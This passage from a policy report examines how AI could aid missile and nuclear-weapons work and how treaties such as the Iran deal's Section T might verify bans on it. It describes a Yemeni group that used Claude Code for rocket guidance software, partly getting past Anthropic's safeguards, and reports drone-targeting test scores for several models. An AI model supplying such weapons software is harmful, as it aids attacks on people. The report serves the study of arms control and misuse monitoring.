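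AI can still help develop missiles by writing their software. The best evidence comes from Yemen. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026), a report on misuse that the company had stopped, describes a cell in the north of the country with three weapons programmes. The first was a guided rocket that homes in on its target at the end of its flight. The second was a multi-stage ballistic missile with a stated range goal above 2,000 km, roughly the distance from northern Yemen to Tel Aviv. The third was a family of missiles labelled R2000, one version of which was a hypersonic glide vehicle, which manoeuvres through the atmosphere at more than five times the speed of sound.

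The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, in place of human software engineers. They used it to write and tune the software that steers and stabilises a vehicle in flight, and to run a flight simulation. They managed several copies of Claude at once, with one writing code, another doing research, and another reviewing the code. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many, but not all, of the group's requests.

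The group then fired a guided rocket. The test appears to have failed, and within hours the members returned to Claude for help working out why. Anthropic has no evidence that they fielded a working weapon. It banned the accounts, but the group had already built an offline simulation toolkit that runs without Claude or commercial engineering software.

Anthropic's account of what the group asked for is good evidence because the company could examine the requests. Its account of everything else is weaker, and it acknowledges that it had only a limited view of the wider programme. Of the three weapons, it reports testing only for the rocket. It reports that the group had ambitions for a ballistic missile, the weapon closest to one that could carry a nuclear warhead, but it does not report a launch. It notes that the users in its weapons-development cases already had relevant expertise and access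 to the hardware. Claude replaced programmers, but the group still needed people who understood rockets. Nobody knows how long the same work would have taken without Claude.

The toolkit matters most for verification. It is an ordinary simulation program that runs without AI, and closing the accounts could not remove it from the group's computers. An inspector who arrived later with a mandate to look for AI models might find none. A survey of the group's machines would not have revealed the heavy computing, because that took place in the data centres that served Claude to its users, outside the group's control. Such a case comes to light because a company monitors its own service, and this monitoring works only while the user depends on the company.

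### Anthropic's tests of weapons software

Anthropic directly tested its models' skill at this kind of programming in *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026). Part of the study covers finding people from their photographs and posts. The rest covers weapons, using a simulated small four-rotor drone with a camera and imperfect sensors, flying in wind.

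The model under test received a written brief and had to write software to fly the drone. It could then try the software in simulated launches, with a limit of 12 in most tasks and 15 in one. After each launch it received the sort of record a human engineer gets from a test flight, revised its code and tried again. It had no internet access or human help. Conditions varied slightly between launches so that a model could not memorise one scenario, but every model faced the same set of conditions.

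Anthropic set three drone tasks for four of its own models and others, including Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot. In the first, the drone had to hit a vehicle that someone had already pointed out in the opening camera frame. In the second, it had to drop a weight within five metres (about the lethal radius of a grenade) of a target. In the third, it had to reach a destination while its satellite positioning failed or gave false readings.

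The table gives the percentage of successful launches in the vehicle task and of successful flights in the payload task.

| Task and setting | Opus 5 | Mythos Preview | Mythos 5 | Kimi K3 | Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hit a parked, brightly coloured vehicle | 80 | 70 | 53 | 15 | 5 |
| Hit a vehicle moving at road speed | 47 | 20 | 17 | 1.6 | 0 |
| Hit a vehicle, average of all nine settings | 20 | 13 | 10 | 1.6 | 0.7 |
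| Drop a payload on a still target | nearly 100 | 92 | nearly 100 | 83 | 92 |
| Drop a payload on a moving target | 76 | 77 | 69 | 53 | under 50 |
| Drop a payload on a weaving target in gusts | 28 | 4 | 7 | almost 0 | almost 0 |

The models did well on easy settings and badly on hard ones. No model could reliably hit a vehicle that was camouflaged, dodging or surrounded by decoys. In the navigation task, when the satellite signal dropped out, Opus 5 typically finished 15 to 20 metres from its destination and came within five metres on about a third of its flights. The two Mythos models finished just under 30 metres away. Kimi K3 and Sonnet 5 kept using the faulty signal and ended more than 100 metres off. All of the models failed most of the time when a false signal drifted slowly.

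A small difference in the table, such as 17 versus 20 per cent, could easily be chance, though a gap between 5 and 80 per cent could not. Each vehicle setting had 60 launches, in five trials of 12, and the launches within a trial used successive versions of the same code. The vehicle scores also include early launches, when the model was still fixing its mistakes, so the finished software was probably better than the percentages suggest.

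Anthropic calls the results a lower bound, because a real group would have the internet, human engineers and actual test flights. But the simulated world was much simpler than a battlefield, and the study did not measure how much faster people work with a model than without one. Anthropic also warns that open-weight models are close enough behind that people should not rely on the gap for safety. Anthropic sells closed models, so it has a commercial interest in that conclusion. The payload scores still support it, since Kimi K3 succeeded in more than half of its flights against a moving target.

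### What carries over to nuclear missiles

The Yemen group's rocket and the simulated drones were conventional weapons, and much of what made them difficult doesn't apply to a nuclear missile. A ballistic missile fires its engines for a few minutes and its warhead then coasts for most of the journey, usually towards a fixed location, so it doesn't need to recognise a target such as a car. A state with a first, crude nuclear weapon could also threaten a city with a missile that might miss by a kilometre. Accuracy matters much more to a state that wants to destroy buried missile silos, and such states generally have a nuclear arsenal already.

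The cycle of writing control software, testing it, reading the flight record and correcting the code does carry over. So does diagnosing a failure, which the Yemen group wanted Claude to do after its test. Nuclear-armed cruise missiles have more in common with the drones, because they fly through the air the whole way and may have to navigate without satellite signals.

But launches are scarce. A model that can fly a simulated drone 12 times has 12 chances to find its mistakes. Few states could fire a dozen long-range missiles to debug a program, and other governments would see the launches. A state can simulate more and launch less, but it needs measurements from real flights to check the simulation. It also needs engines, a heat shield that survives the return through the atmosphere, and a warhead small enough to fit, all of which someone has to build even if software helps design them.

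There is little public evidence on AI in actual nuclear missile programmes. The Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI (2026) found indications that India uses AI in manufacturing and managing the production of nuclear-capable missiles such as the Agni and Prithvi. This evidence covers only production, not how the missiles find their targets. SIPRI also notes that official Indian sources mostly discuss civil nuclear uses or theory.

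Missile computing is a poor target for inspectors because it fits on a laptop and aerospace students learn to do it. Weapons work can also be mixed with other work. In a Russian case in Anthropic's September report, a team of freelancers building software for a swarm of attack drones had nine accounts, eight of which contained only ordinary freelance work. Inspectors would have to read a lot of unrelated code to find the part that mattered, and they can learn more about a missile by watching engine tests and flights.

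Negotiators should cover missile computing only where engineers are fitting a nuclear warhead to a missile. Even then, the code will rarely prove that the warhead is nuclear. A trajectory program uses the payload's weight, which can be the same for nuclear and conventional warheads. Letters, drawings and purchase orders are more likely to show which kind the engineers intended.

### Weapons simulation

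Governments and companies have published almost nothing on how well AI models help to simulate a nuclear explosive. Secrecy explains much of the gap. A company that tested its model on weapons physics would need classified knowledge to check the answers, and if they were right, it would have a dangerous document.

Anthropic has published an experiment on AI assistance in biology, but no comparable nuclear experiment is public. For its February 2026 system card on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic gave twenty biologists with doctorates up to 20 hours to plan unusual laboratory work, some with the model and some with only the internet. The group with the model scored about twice as high, although the graders judged no single plan both highly creative and likely to succeed. Readers can challenge the experiment because its design and result are public.

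Since early 2024, Anthropic has relied on the US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency that maintains the American nuclear stockpile, to test Claude for nuclear risks. Anthropic does no such testing itself. NNSA staff try to get dangerous nuclear help from Claude in a secure setting, then share only high-level metrics and guidance with the company, which doesn't publish the results.

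According to the February card, current models fell short of substantially helping a moderately resourced state weapons programme. That threshold covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons together, and nearly all the evidence in the card is biological, so the card alone can't support a conclusion about weapons simulation. The NNSA's findings remain secret.

The partnership produced one set of public numbers. In 2025 Anthropic described a classifier, a program that sorts conversations, which it had built from risk indicators supplied by the NNSA. On several hundred invented prompts, the classifier caught 94.8 per cent of those about nuclear weapons development and raised no false alarms. Its overall accuracy was 96.2 per cent. These figures imply that nearly three-quarters of the prompts were about weapons, whereas such conversations are rare in real use. The test therefore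 can't show how often the classifier would flag harmless conversations in real use, where it did flag some discussions of events in the Middle East.

The result is mildly encouraging for verification because American weapons specialists were able to write down unclassified signs that usually separate weapons work from nuclear energy, medicine and policy. But the test measured only whether a program could recognise a dangerous question, not how good Claude's answer would have been.

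Recent company documents don't fill the gap. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) reports tests related to chemical and biological weapons. It mentions weapons development in general among several fields where AI might dramatically speed up research, and concludes that the model has not reached that point. It gives two reasons, both about AI research. Anthropic had not seen AI double the pace of the company's progress for any sustained period, and the model could not replace its senior researchers. Neither reason shows whether the model can help a physicist at a weapons laboratory.

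In April 2025, OpenAI listed nuclear and radiological risk among areas that might cause severe harm but did not yet meet its criteria for regular tracking, and said it was working on ways to evaluate them. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) gives ratings for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risk, and the ability of AI to improve itself, but not for nuclear risk. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet legal requirements, includes nuclear weapons in a broader risk category.

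Researchers outside the companies have mostly studied related questions. *AI Implications for Chemical, Biological, Radiological, and Nuclear Defense Policy and Programs* (Hersman, Blackwelder and Parachini, 2026), a paper from the research organisation RAND, sets out an agenda for future work and does not test any model. Shaw, Williams and colleagues (2025), in a study for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, listed a greater risk of proliferation and nuclear terrorism among the dangers of commercial innovation. A report from the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation (VCDNP) discusses whether advanced AI could help criminals or other attackers compromise nuclear materials and facilities.

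Of these documents, Frontier Model Forum's *Research Update* (2026) best explains why the evidence is missing. The Forum, an industry body for the leading AI companies, held workshops on nuclear risk with the Vienna centre in 2025. Experts at the workshops warned that the risk is hard to assess without deep nuclear expertise and classified information. The Forum avoided this problem by studying theft and sabotage, which come before weapons development. According to its *AI-Nuclear Workstream*, the Forum will also limit what it publishes to material that experts have reviewed, because publication could inform the wrong people or draw their attention to the subject.

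Outsiders can't tell from this silence whether the NNSA found a serious danger, so it shouldn't reassure them. The NNSA may have found that models offer little beyond what textbooks already contain, or it may have found something worrying and classified it. The decision to build a classifier shows that both partners thought the danger worth guarding against, but a cautious company would do that before it was sure the danger was real.

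The Frontier Model Forum judges that the main obstacle for a malicious actor is getting suitable nuclear material, not a lack of hazardous knowledge. That is persuasive for terrorist groups but less so for some states. A government such as Iran's, which has already produced highly enriched uranium, has overcome most of that obstacle. The Forum's finding therefore applies least well to such states, which a new agreement would most need to cover.

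Even so, a state can't develop a weapon through computation alone. Its scientists have to compare a simulation with experiments before they can trust it, and the experiments need people, buildings and instruments. An AI surrogate inherits any errors in the simulation that supplied its training data, and a country that has never tested a weapon has less data for finding those errors. AI might help its scientists write programs faster and explore more options, but how much time that would save is unknown.

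Negotiators should nevertheless prioritize weapons simulation over the other two tasks. It has the fewest innocent explanations, so an inspector would learn the most from finding it, whether a person or an AI model had written the program. Some civilian physicists need related calculations, for instance in fusion energy research, but a state could declare that work in advance. Any undeclared simulation would be much harder to explain.

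## Writing the rule and giving inspectors authority to check it

Negotiators who want a rule on weapons simulation have one real precedent. In Section T of the 2015 Iran deal, Iran promised not to engage in "designing, developing, acquiring, or using computer models to simulate nuclear explosive devices". This names the right activity, but the drafters attached no procedure for checking it. Within two years the parties were arguing about whether the IAEA could check it, and whether that was the agency's job at all.

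### What Section T bans

The UN Security Council's *Resolution 2231* (2015) includes the deal's full text as an annex. Two of the four items in Section T are flat bans, one on the computer models and the other on a type of neutron source and the special materials for making it. The other two cover certain detonation systems and certain cameras and X-ray machines for recording explosions. Iran could have this equipment if the Joint Commission, a committee of the deal's parties, approved a non-nuclear purpose and the equipment was subject to monitoring.

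The wording helps explain why computer models got no such exception. The equipment items cover anything "suitable for" a nuclear explosive device or its development, so they apply to equipment because of what it can do, even if its user has a civilian purpose. Oil exploration laboratories, for example, use some of the same detonation systems, and the drafters needed a way to let them continue. The item on computer models depends on what the model is for. A program that simulates the air around a wing is not a model "to simulate nuclear explosive devices", so its user needs no permission. Simulating a bomb had no civilian purpose that the commission could have approved.

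Section T is strictest about the activity that inspectors would normally hear least about. A laboratory that wants a controlled camera has to apply for it, and the commission learns from the application who has the camera, where it is and what it is for, but nobody has to apply to use a physics program that could serve either purpose.

Section T doesn't mention AI, but it already covers much of it. A surrogate that imitates a bomb simulation is a computer model that simulates a bomb, and training one counts as developing it. An engineer who uses a general language model to write a bomb simulation is still designing a simulation, even though the language model isn't one. But the ban covers acquiring and using a model, not keeping one, so a state could argue that leaving an old program on a disk doesn't violate it. Section T also doesn't require anyone to keep records.

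Section T has no expiry date, unlike many of the deal's other limits. But the parties wrote that the deal's provisions "should not be considered as setting precedents for any other state", as Hibbs and Persbo (2015) point out in *Verification in Iran*. Another government could cite that line to resist accepting the same clause.

### The argument over verifying it

Eight days after the parties concluded the Iran nuclear deal, Heinonen, the IAEA's former safeguards chief, told a US House task force that items such as computer models had a "lack of easy signature to spot" (*Testimony on 'The Iran Nuclear Deal and Its Impact on Terrorism Financing'*, 2015). A signature here is a physical trace, such as a uranium particle on a door handle.

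For more than a year after the deal took effect, the IAEA's quarterly reports did not mention Section T. In June 2017 the agency added a sentence saying that its verification of several sections, including T, "continues". Albright and Heinonen (2017), in *Verifying Section T of the Iran Nuclear Deal*, objected that the sentence did not make clear whether inspectors had verified anything or had merely followed published research. They wanted the agency to treat Section T as it treats declared nuclear plants. Iran would declare the equipment and sites covered by the section, and inspectors would visit the sites, including military ones, to check for misuse.

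That plan suits cameras better than computer models, because a camera has a serial number and stands in a particular room. Iran was not allowed any bomb simulations, so it had no permitted ones to declare. But it could have declared past work, which was one of the things the IAEA wanted.

Yukiya Amano, then head of the IAEA, told Reuters in September 2017 that "our tools are limited", according to Business Recorder's *IAEA chief calls for clarity on disputed section of Iran nuclear deal* (2017). He said Iran had agreed in other sections to submit declarations, accept safeguards or ensure access, but he saw no such commitment in Section T. The text supports his reading. Section T only lists things that Iran will not do. Section R, by contrast, requires Iran to give the IAEA an inventory of every centrifuge rotor tube, report any changes, and declare the machines that make the tubes. Section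 S gives inspectors access to check research on separating uranium isotopes.

Amano returned to the subject that November. *U.N. Nuclear Agency Counters Trump Objections to Iran Deal* (Manson, 2017) reported that he thought more clarity would be "very helpful", for instance through a baseline declaration. A baseline declaration is a state's initial statement of the equipment, sites and past work that an agreement covers, and inspectors check later findings against it.

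Section T doesn't mention the IAEA, so Russia argued that the agency had no authority over it. Western governments and the agency disagreed.

*There Is No Crisis in JCPOA Section T* (Blanc 2017), written for the Carnegie Endowment, defended the deal on both points. The Security Council had asked the IAEA to verify Iran's nuclear-related commitments, and neither the Council nor the IAEA's Board had made an exception for Section T. Blanc also reported that the IAEA believed the Additional Protocol, which Iran was then applying, gave it the tools to do roughly 90 to 95 per cent of the Section T work. None of the situations in the remaining 5 to 10 per cent had yet come up.

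The figure is only partly reassuring. It is a rough, second-hand estimate for all four items together, and Blanc doesn't say which activities make up the remainder. Computer modelling may well be one of them, since the Additional Protocol mostly lets inspectors examine places and materials. The figure also measures how much of the task the agency had legal tools for, not the chance that those tools would find anything. For example, an inspector with the right to enter a laboratory might still learn nothing from its computers.

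Brookings' *Preventing Iranian nuclear weapons work* (2017), a commentary by someone who had confronted foreign governments over Iranian nuclear activities, gives a more balanced assessment. It finds some merit in the criticisms but considers them exaggerated. Its best argument is that a broad ban makes a violation easier to argue. If Iran has no accepted use for something without the commission's approval, an accuser has to show only that Iran is working with it, without a long dispute over why. The commentary acknowledges that someone has to find the evidence first, and it describes regular inspections as reassuring but not conclusive.

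The argument is stronger for a camera than for a program. Finding a program that can simulate only a bomb nearly settles the question of its purpose. But if the program can also simulate a fusion experiment, the accuser has to show what the user did with it, and its purpose is again in dispute.

Blanc had the better case on legal authority, but Heinonen was right to doubt that inspectors would find anything, because a mandate to verify something doesn't supply the means. Their disagreement about declarations matters more for the next agreement. Blanc expected any Iranian declaration to be incomplete and misleading, and thought intelligence was more reliable. He was probably right about what Iran would have written, but a false declaration is still useful. If a state declares no past modelling and inspectors later find some, they can show that the declaration was false, which is much easier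 than proving what a piece of software was for.

### What inspectors can legally ask for

Panda and his co-author James McKeon distinguish two kinds of nuclear verification. In the first, the IAEA checks inside a country that civilian nuclear material is not going into weapons. In the second, the parties to an arms control treaty check one another's behaviour against agreed limits. They warn that people who draw on nuclear history to think about AI tend to conflate the two. Section T also mixed them, because the parties asked an agency whose methods were built around material to verify a promise about behaviour.

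For Iran, the agency's authority came from three instruments, each reaching further than the one before.

The comprehensive safeguards agreement that the NPT requires empowers the IAEA to detect diverted nuclear material and undeclared nuclear activities, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program* (2026). A physicist who simulates a bomb in an ordinary office has diverted no material, and the agreement gives inspectors no routine right to enter that office. The IAEA's Board can demand urgent action without waiting for a dispute to end, but only to verify that material is not going into weapons. The agency can also request a special inspection, although Hibbs and Persbo expected that Iran would have had to agree to it.

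The IAEA can still ask questions, and it has asked Iran about computing. In May 2014, before the nuclear deal, Iran agreed to provide information on five subjects that might relate to weapons development, including Iranian studies and papers on modelling and calculation. The Congressional Research Service reports that Iran did so for four of the five. The IAEA's Board closed the wider inquiry in December 2015. Hibbs and Persbo explain that during the inquiry the agency had to rely on the safeguards agreement and whatever extra permission Iran chose to give.

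Under the Additional Protocol, inspectors can go to declared sites at 24 hours' notice, or two hours in some cases, and can take environmental samples at places the state has not declared. But states must report only fuel-cycle research, not weapon design, and the protocol has no procedure for examining a computer. Inspectors who get into the building can still look around and ask people what they are working on, and they would probably make most of their progress this way.

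Section Q of the Iran deal went furthest. It applied to "activities inconsistent with the JCPOA" at undeclared places, whether or not the activities involved nuclear material, so it covered everything in Section T. Its procedure had five steps.

1. The IAEA told Iran what it was worried about and asked for an explanation. Iran had no deadline for answering.
2. If the answer didn't settle the matter, the IAEA could request access, giving its reasons in writing along with the relevant information. This request started the clock.
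3. Iran could propose some other way of settling the question. The two sides had 14 days from the request to reach an arrangement.
4. If they failed, the Joint Commission had up to 7 days to advise on what Iran should do, by consensus or by the votes of at least five of its eight members.
5. Iran then had 3 days to do it.

The steps with deadlines add up to 24 days. The eight members were Iran, Russia, China, the United States, Britain, France, Germany and the European Union, so the five Western members could outvote the rest. When the United States left the deal in 2018, the other four Western members were one vote short of the five they needed.

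A 24-day delay is tolerable for a uranium plant. Hibbs and Persbo judged that it would not erase the key traces of nuclear material, and that intelligence agencies might notice a rush to move equipment out. Heinonen worried about small-scale work, and above all about work without nuclear material, where Iran would have time for "scrubbing". He recalled that some of Iran's concealment in 2003 had left nothing for environmental sampling to find. Computer files are an extreme case, because somebody can replace a disk in an afternoon without a truck for a satellite to photograph. The warning also comes at the first step, before the 24 days begin.

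Heinonen also expected evidence to be a problem. The IAEA had to justify its request, but governments that supply intelligence don't always share the details, even with allies. A lead about a computer program may well come from an intercepted message or a human source inside the project, the kind of source a government least wants to expose.

Negotiators would have to win all of this again because the deal with Iran has collapsed. Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol in February 2021, according to the Congressional Research Service, so only the safeguards agreement remains.

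### Four ways to define the forbidden work

Panda and McKeon call definitions and mechanics "really annoying (and critical)", which is true here. A drafter can define forbidden computing by its purpose, by naming software, by setting a compute threshold or by naming institutions.

A purpose rule forbids simulating a nuclear explosive, whatever the tool. It doesn't go out of date when the software changes, and it doesn't restrict most civilian scientists. The obvious way to evade it is to disguise weapons work as civilian research. In *Iran's Likely Violations of Section T*, Gorwitz, Giveh and Albright (2024) accuse Iran of doing this with weapons-related modelling and spreading the work across universities. A purpose rule can also overreach if the accuser decides what the purpose was, because physicists studying fusion or the behaviour of metals can look suspicious to someone who wants to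 find a violation.

A list of software gives everyone more certainty, and export-control bodies already use such lists. The Missile Technology Control Regime, a group of states that coordinate their controls on missile exports, has long listed software specially designed to model or simulate the missiles it covers. The Nuclear Suppliers Group's dual-use list mostly treats software as an accessory to listed equipment, such as machine tools. Both regimes exempt software in the public domain, which includes open-weight models. An arms agreement with the same exemption would leave out the tools a state could most easily get, even if the exemption is sensible in an export rule.

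Amano wanted clearer definitions of the technology in Section T, and the IAEA's technical managers reportedly wanted detailed specifications for the equipment. Blanc thought this was a mistake. He argued that a specific list might in effect allow Iran to use equipment and do research "just under the identified thresholds", and might stop inspectors from following up suspicions based on context. He preferred that inspectors investigate case by case, and noted that the agency could already consult the Nuclear Suppliers Group's specifications.

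His objection is even stronger for software than for equipment. An engineer who wants a camera just below the listed speed has to find somebody who makes one, but a listed program can be rewritten so that it is no longer on the list, and an AI model can write much of the code. A list broad enough to prevent this would cover standard engineering software used by thousands of companies.

A compute threshold would forbid, or require a state to declare, any job above a certain number of operations. It appeals to people who think of chips as the new uranium. Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* describes a proposal to track how much compute each country uses for military AI, by analogy with nuclear material. But work with AI models, like missile calculations, can be small. Suppose an engineering group takes an open-weight model with 30 billion parameters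 (the learned numbers inside it) and fine-tunes it, which means training it a little further on material of the group's own choosing. The material is 10 million tokens, or word fragments, about as much text as a hundred books. By the usual rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter per token:

6 × (3 × 10^10) × 10^7 = 1.8 × 10^18 operations

The European Union's AI Act uses a threshold of 10^25 operations to identify general-purpose models that it presumes pose systemic risks. The engineers' job is more than five million times smaller, and a single modern AI chip doing 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second would finish it in about 75 minutes. A threshold low enough to cover the engineers would also cover almost anyone who used such a chip for an afternoon. A high threshold would miss them and cover chatbot developers, whom inspectors are not looking for.

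The fourth possibility is to name institutions, such as a defence ministry's research organisation and the laboratories that work for it. Inspectors like this because they know where to look, and they can learn who works at each institution, who funds it, and what it buys. But the state can move the project to a university or private company that isn't on the list. If negotiators then add every university with a physics department, they put the country's students under suspicion, and the government will have good reason to refuse.

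The table shows how each rule would treat three cases. In the first, a university trains an AI model on simulations of airflow around wind turbines. In the second, engineers fine-tune an open-weight model to help them write a bomb simulation. In the third, a trading company rents servers abroad and weapons scientists run a simulation on them.

| Rule | University airflow model | Fine-tuned open-weight model | Rented foreign servers |
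|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Allowed | Forbidden, but hard to prove | Forbidden, but hard to prove |
| Listed software | Allowed, unless the list includes common packages | Missed, because the new model is on no list | Caught only if the program is on the list |
| Compute threshold | Allowed, unless the threshold is very low | Missed | Probably missed |
| Institution | Caught if the university is on the list | Missed if the engineers work elsewhere | Missed, because the customer is a trading company |

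Only the purpose rule gives the right legal answer in all three cases, so it should define what is forbidden. Lists of software and institutions are more useful for deciding what a state has to declare. An evader can still get around the lists, but using an unlisted program to simulate a bomb would still be forbidden.

### A sample clause and three tests

The illustrative clause below extends Section T along these lines. It does not come from any existing agreement or proposal, and its deadlines are placeholders.

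> 1. The State shall not design, develop, train, adapt, acquire, keep or use any computer model, including an AI model, to simulate a nuclear explosive device or to help produce such a simulation.
> 2. Paragraph 1 applies to everyone under the State's jurisdiction and everyone working on its behalf, wherever the computer is.
> 3. Within 90 days the State shall declare any past work of this kind and place the surviving files under IAEA seal. Keeping them under seal does not breach paragraph 1.
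> 4. The State shall also declare civilian projects at the institutions and with the types of software listed in the annex. Paragraph 1 still applies to projects the annex does not cover.
> 5. When the IAEA gives reasons to suspect a breach, the State shall at once preserve the relevant files, logs and accounts. Within seven days it shall give inspectors managed access to them and to the people who did the work.
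> 6. The State shall require its nationals and companies to let foreign computing providers release the records of any account under investigation.

Managed access means inspection under agreed limits that protect secrets unrelated to what is being checked. Paragraph 3 requires old files to be sealed because a ban on keeping them would give a state an excuse to destroy evidence of its past work.

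Paragraph 5 is meant to address the weakness in Section Q. The duty to preserve files begins with the IAEA's first notice because that is when a guilty user would start deleting them. Inspectors may never prove what a deleted program did, but they may be able to show that somebody wiped a server the day after the notice arrived, which would itself be a breach. Some systems delete old logs automatically, so inspectors should ask about a gap in the records before accusing anyone. Panda and McKeon's advice to avoid worst-case thinking applies to inspectors as well as governments.

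The rule allows the university's airflow model. Paragraph 1 does not apply to the researchers because they are not simulating a bomb, and they have nothing to declare unless the annex lists their department or software. Nervous negotiators might list all fluid-dynamics software, and the IAEA would then have to read thousands of declarations about turbines, car bodies and blood flow. Common software should therefore stay out of the annex, although inspectors would then learn about a weapons project hidden in the same department only from a tip or by chance. If they did, they could use paragraph 5 to gain access.

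The engineers with the open-weight model are in breach. The original Section T would probably have applied to them once they began designing a simulation. The words "adapt" and "help produce" also cover the earlier stage, when they are fine-tuning a model that will not run the simulation itself but will help write the program that does. Downloading the original model for ordinary programming remains lawful, which is necessary because half the country's software companies may have done the same.

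Proving the breach is much harder. An inspector can learn almost nothing by looking at the model's file of learned numbers. The training material would be the best evidence, but the engineers may have deleted it. Inspectors could question the model, but a refusal or a poor answer would prove little, and only someone with weapons expertise could judge a good one. Heinonen noted in 2015 that IAEA rules don't allow outside experts to serve as designated inspectors, although the agency can call them in to help. The agreement would need to specify in advance who these experts may be and what they may take away, because a model that gave good answers would itself be dangerous to copy.

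The clause's worst gap concerns rented servers. Paragraph 2 bans the work wherever the computer is, as Section T arguably already did, but an agreement with Iran can't oblige a cloud company in another country to open its records. Paragraph 6 removes one obstacle by obtaining the customer's consent, but this helps only if the state can identify the customer and is willing to put pressure on it. A trading company set up to hide weapons work will not consent. The country that hosts the servers would have to make its own commitment, backed by a law that requires providers to know who their customers are, keep records for a fixed period and answer the IAEA's questions. Without that commitment, a state could follow all the rules for computers on its own territory and do the forbidden work abroad.

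## Declaring and locating the computers

Inspectors have to know that a computer exists before they can check what it is doing. Safeguards begin with a state's own list of its nuclear material, and an agreement covering weapons computing would need a similar list of computers. No nuclear agreement has required one, but in the late 1990s the United States tried to keep track of powerful computers it had sold abroad, and it is now trying to do the same with AI chips.

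### What the state would declare

The operator of a nuclear plant files a Physical Inventory Listing, which itemises all the nuclear material there by type, quantity, form and exact location, and notes any changes since the last report. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) looks for AI counterparts to 24 IAEA tools and matches this one with a "Hardware Inventory Report", in which a data centre would confidentially list its chips, memory, storage, networking and cooling equipment. Krawec rates the idea's feasibility as low for now because no international body has the power to demand such a report. This objection matters less here than it does for worldwide rules on AI, because an agreement with a single state could give the IAEA the power to demand reports from that state.

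For weapons work, the declaration should contain:

- the address of each site, with its owner and operator;
- the type, number and serial numbers of its accelerators (chips built for the heavy arithmetic of AI) and of its supercomputer processors;
- fast network links to other sites;
- computing power rented abroad, with the names of the provider and the account holder.

Network links belong on the list because several modest sites can work as one large one. Shilov (2026) reports in *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters* that these limits are already pushing operators to spread clusters of that size across several data centres. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues deliberately make the worst-case assumption that developers will be able to train large models across scattered sites with little loss of efficiency. In that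 case, inspectors have to cover small data centres as well as large ones.

US export rules offer a partial model for declaring rented capacity. Since January 2026, companies that want to sell chips such as Nvidia's H200 to China have had to give the US government a list of intended remote users in certain countries, including Belarus, China and Cuba, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*. Under an arms agreement, the customer's government would supply this information instead.

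A state under sanctions has an extra reason to leave chips off its declaration. If it bought them from smugglers, the serial numbers could lead investigators to its suppliers. Negotiators might have to promise that nobody will use the declaration to prosecute past sales, but the governments that enforce export controls would dislike that promise.

### Where the comparison with uranium fails

Nuclear accountants check a declaration with a simple sum:

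opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock = material unaccounted for

The answer should be close to zero, allowing for measurement error.

In some ways chips suit this method better than uranium does, because they have serial numbers and don't need to be weighed. Harack and colleagues favour controls on chips because physical objects are easier to control than data or algorithms, the other main inputs to AI.

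A very small share of a country's accelerators could be enough for a weapons group. Iran's stock of highly enriched uranium was enough for about ten bombs, so one bomb's worth was a tenth of the total. But if a country has 20,000 accelerators and a weapons group needs 100, the group needs only half a per cent of them, and ordinary bookkeeping mistakes could hide that many.

Chips also fail, and operators replace them. A manager can report a hundred working chips as broken and send them elsewhere, so inspectors have to see the broken ones. An accelerator card fits in a suitcase and gives off no radiation that border detectors could pick up. Most of the chips in any country belong to companies, universities and hospitals that have nothing to do with weapons, and a full national list would reveal a good deal about their business. Far fewer organizations hold nuclear material, and they are used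 to inspectors.

### Visits to exported computers in the 1990s

In 1996 the US government stopped requiring licences for most sales of high-performance computers to civilian customers, and left sellers to work out whether a customer was really military. The following year several computers went to Russian nuclear weapons laboratories without a licence. The Congressional Research Service's *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* explains that such commercial machines could be used to simulate nuclear tests. Congress responded to the sales with a law covering 50 countries of concern. Sellers had to notify the Commerce Department before exporting any computer above 2,000 MTOPS (millions of theoretical operations per second) to these countries, and the department had to visit every such computer after delivery.

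The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, examined the results in *Export Controls* (1999). Over about thirteen months, sellers gave notice of 938 proposed exports. Government agencies let 828 go ahead and objected to 101, of which 16 later received licences. The visits were less successful. The table covers the law's first year.

| Destination | Computers exported | Visits completed |
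|---|---|---|
| China | 191 | 1 |
| Israel | 82 | 42 |
| Russia | 33 | 21 |
| India | 29 | 20 |
| Fifteen others | 55 | 20 |
| Total | 390 | 104 (27%) |

China refused visits to 105 of its computers on grounds of sovereignty, because they had arrived before the two governments reached a legally non-binding arrangement on visits in June 1998. Another 82 arrived later but were not covered by the arrangement, because the sellers had not obtained a Chinese certificate, which they were not yet required to get.

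Following a checklist, the visitors noted the serial number and any upgrades, asked who had remote access and why, and considered whether the security looked too strict for a commercial firm. The Commerce Department reported that all 104 completed visits were favourable, meaning that an official had seen the computer and noticed nothing inconsistent with its stated use. But in one unfinished check, two computers sent to a distributor had apparently gone on to a military customer.

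GAO's *Export Controls* reports of 1998 and 2000 both concluded that such visits verify where a computer is but not how it is used. GAO's 2004 *Export Controls* report, which covered dual-use exports in general, found that checks after shipment gave only "limited assurance" of proper use.

The threshold became outdated even faster than the programme. In July 1999 the government raised the licensing level for civilian customers from 7,000 to 12,300 MTOPS and announced that the level for military customers would rise from 2,000 to 6,500. The threshold for required visits stayed at 2,000. The Commerce Department warned that visiting every computer would soon be impossible, because computers were becoming more powerful and cheaper. GAO replied, fairly, that the department had offered no analysis to show when this would happen, but the department was right. Within a few years officials were asking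 for reports on licensed exports to these countries only for computers above 190,000 MTOPS, 95 times the level in the law.

A 2026 summary of the statute, PolicyRisk's *Post-shipment Verification of Export of High Performance Computers*, still gives 2,000 MTOPS, or two billion operations a second. The laptop that simulated a million missile flights earlier in this report does about fifty times as many, though the two measures are not quite the same. A number like this in an agreement will also become outdated, so it belongs in an annex that a technical committee can revise, not in the main text.

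### Following chips through sales records and visits

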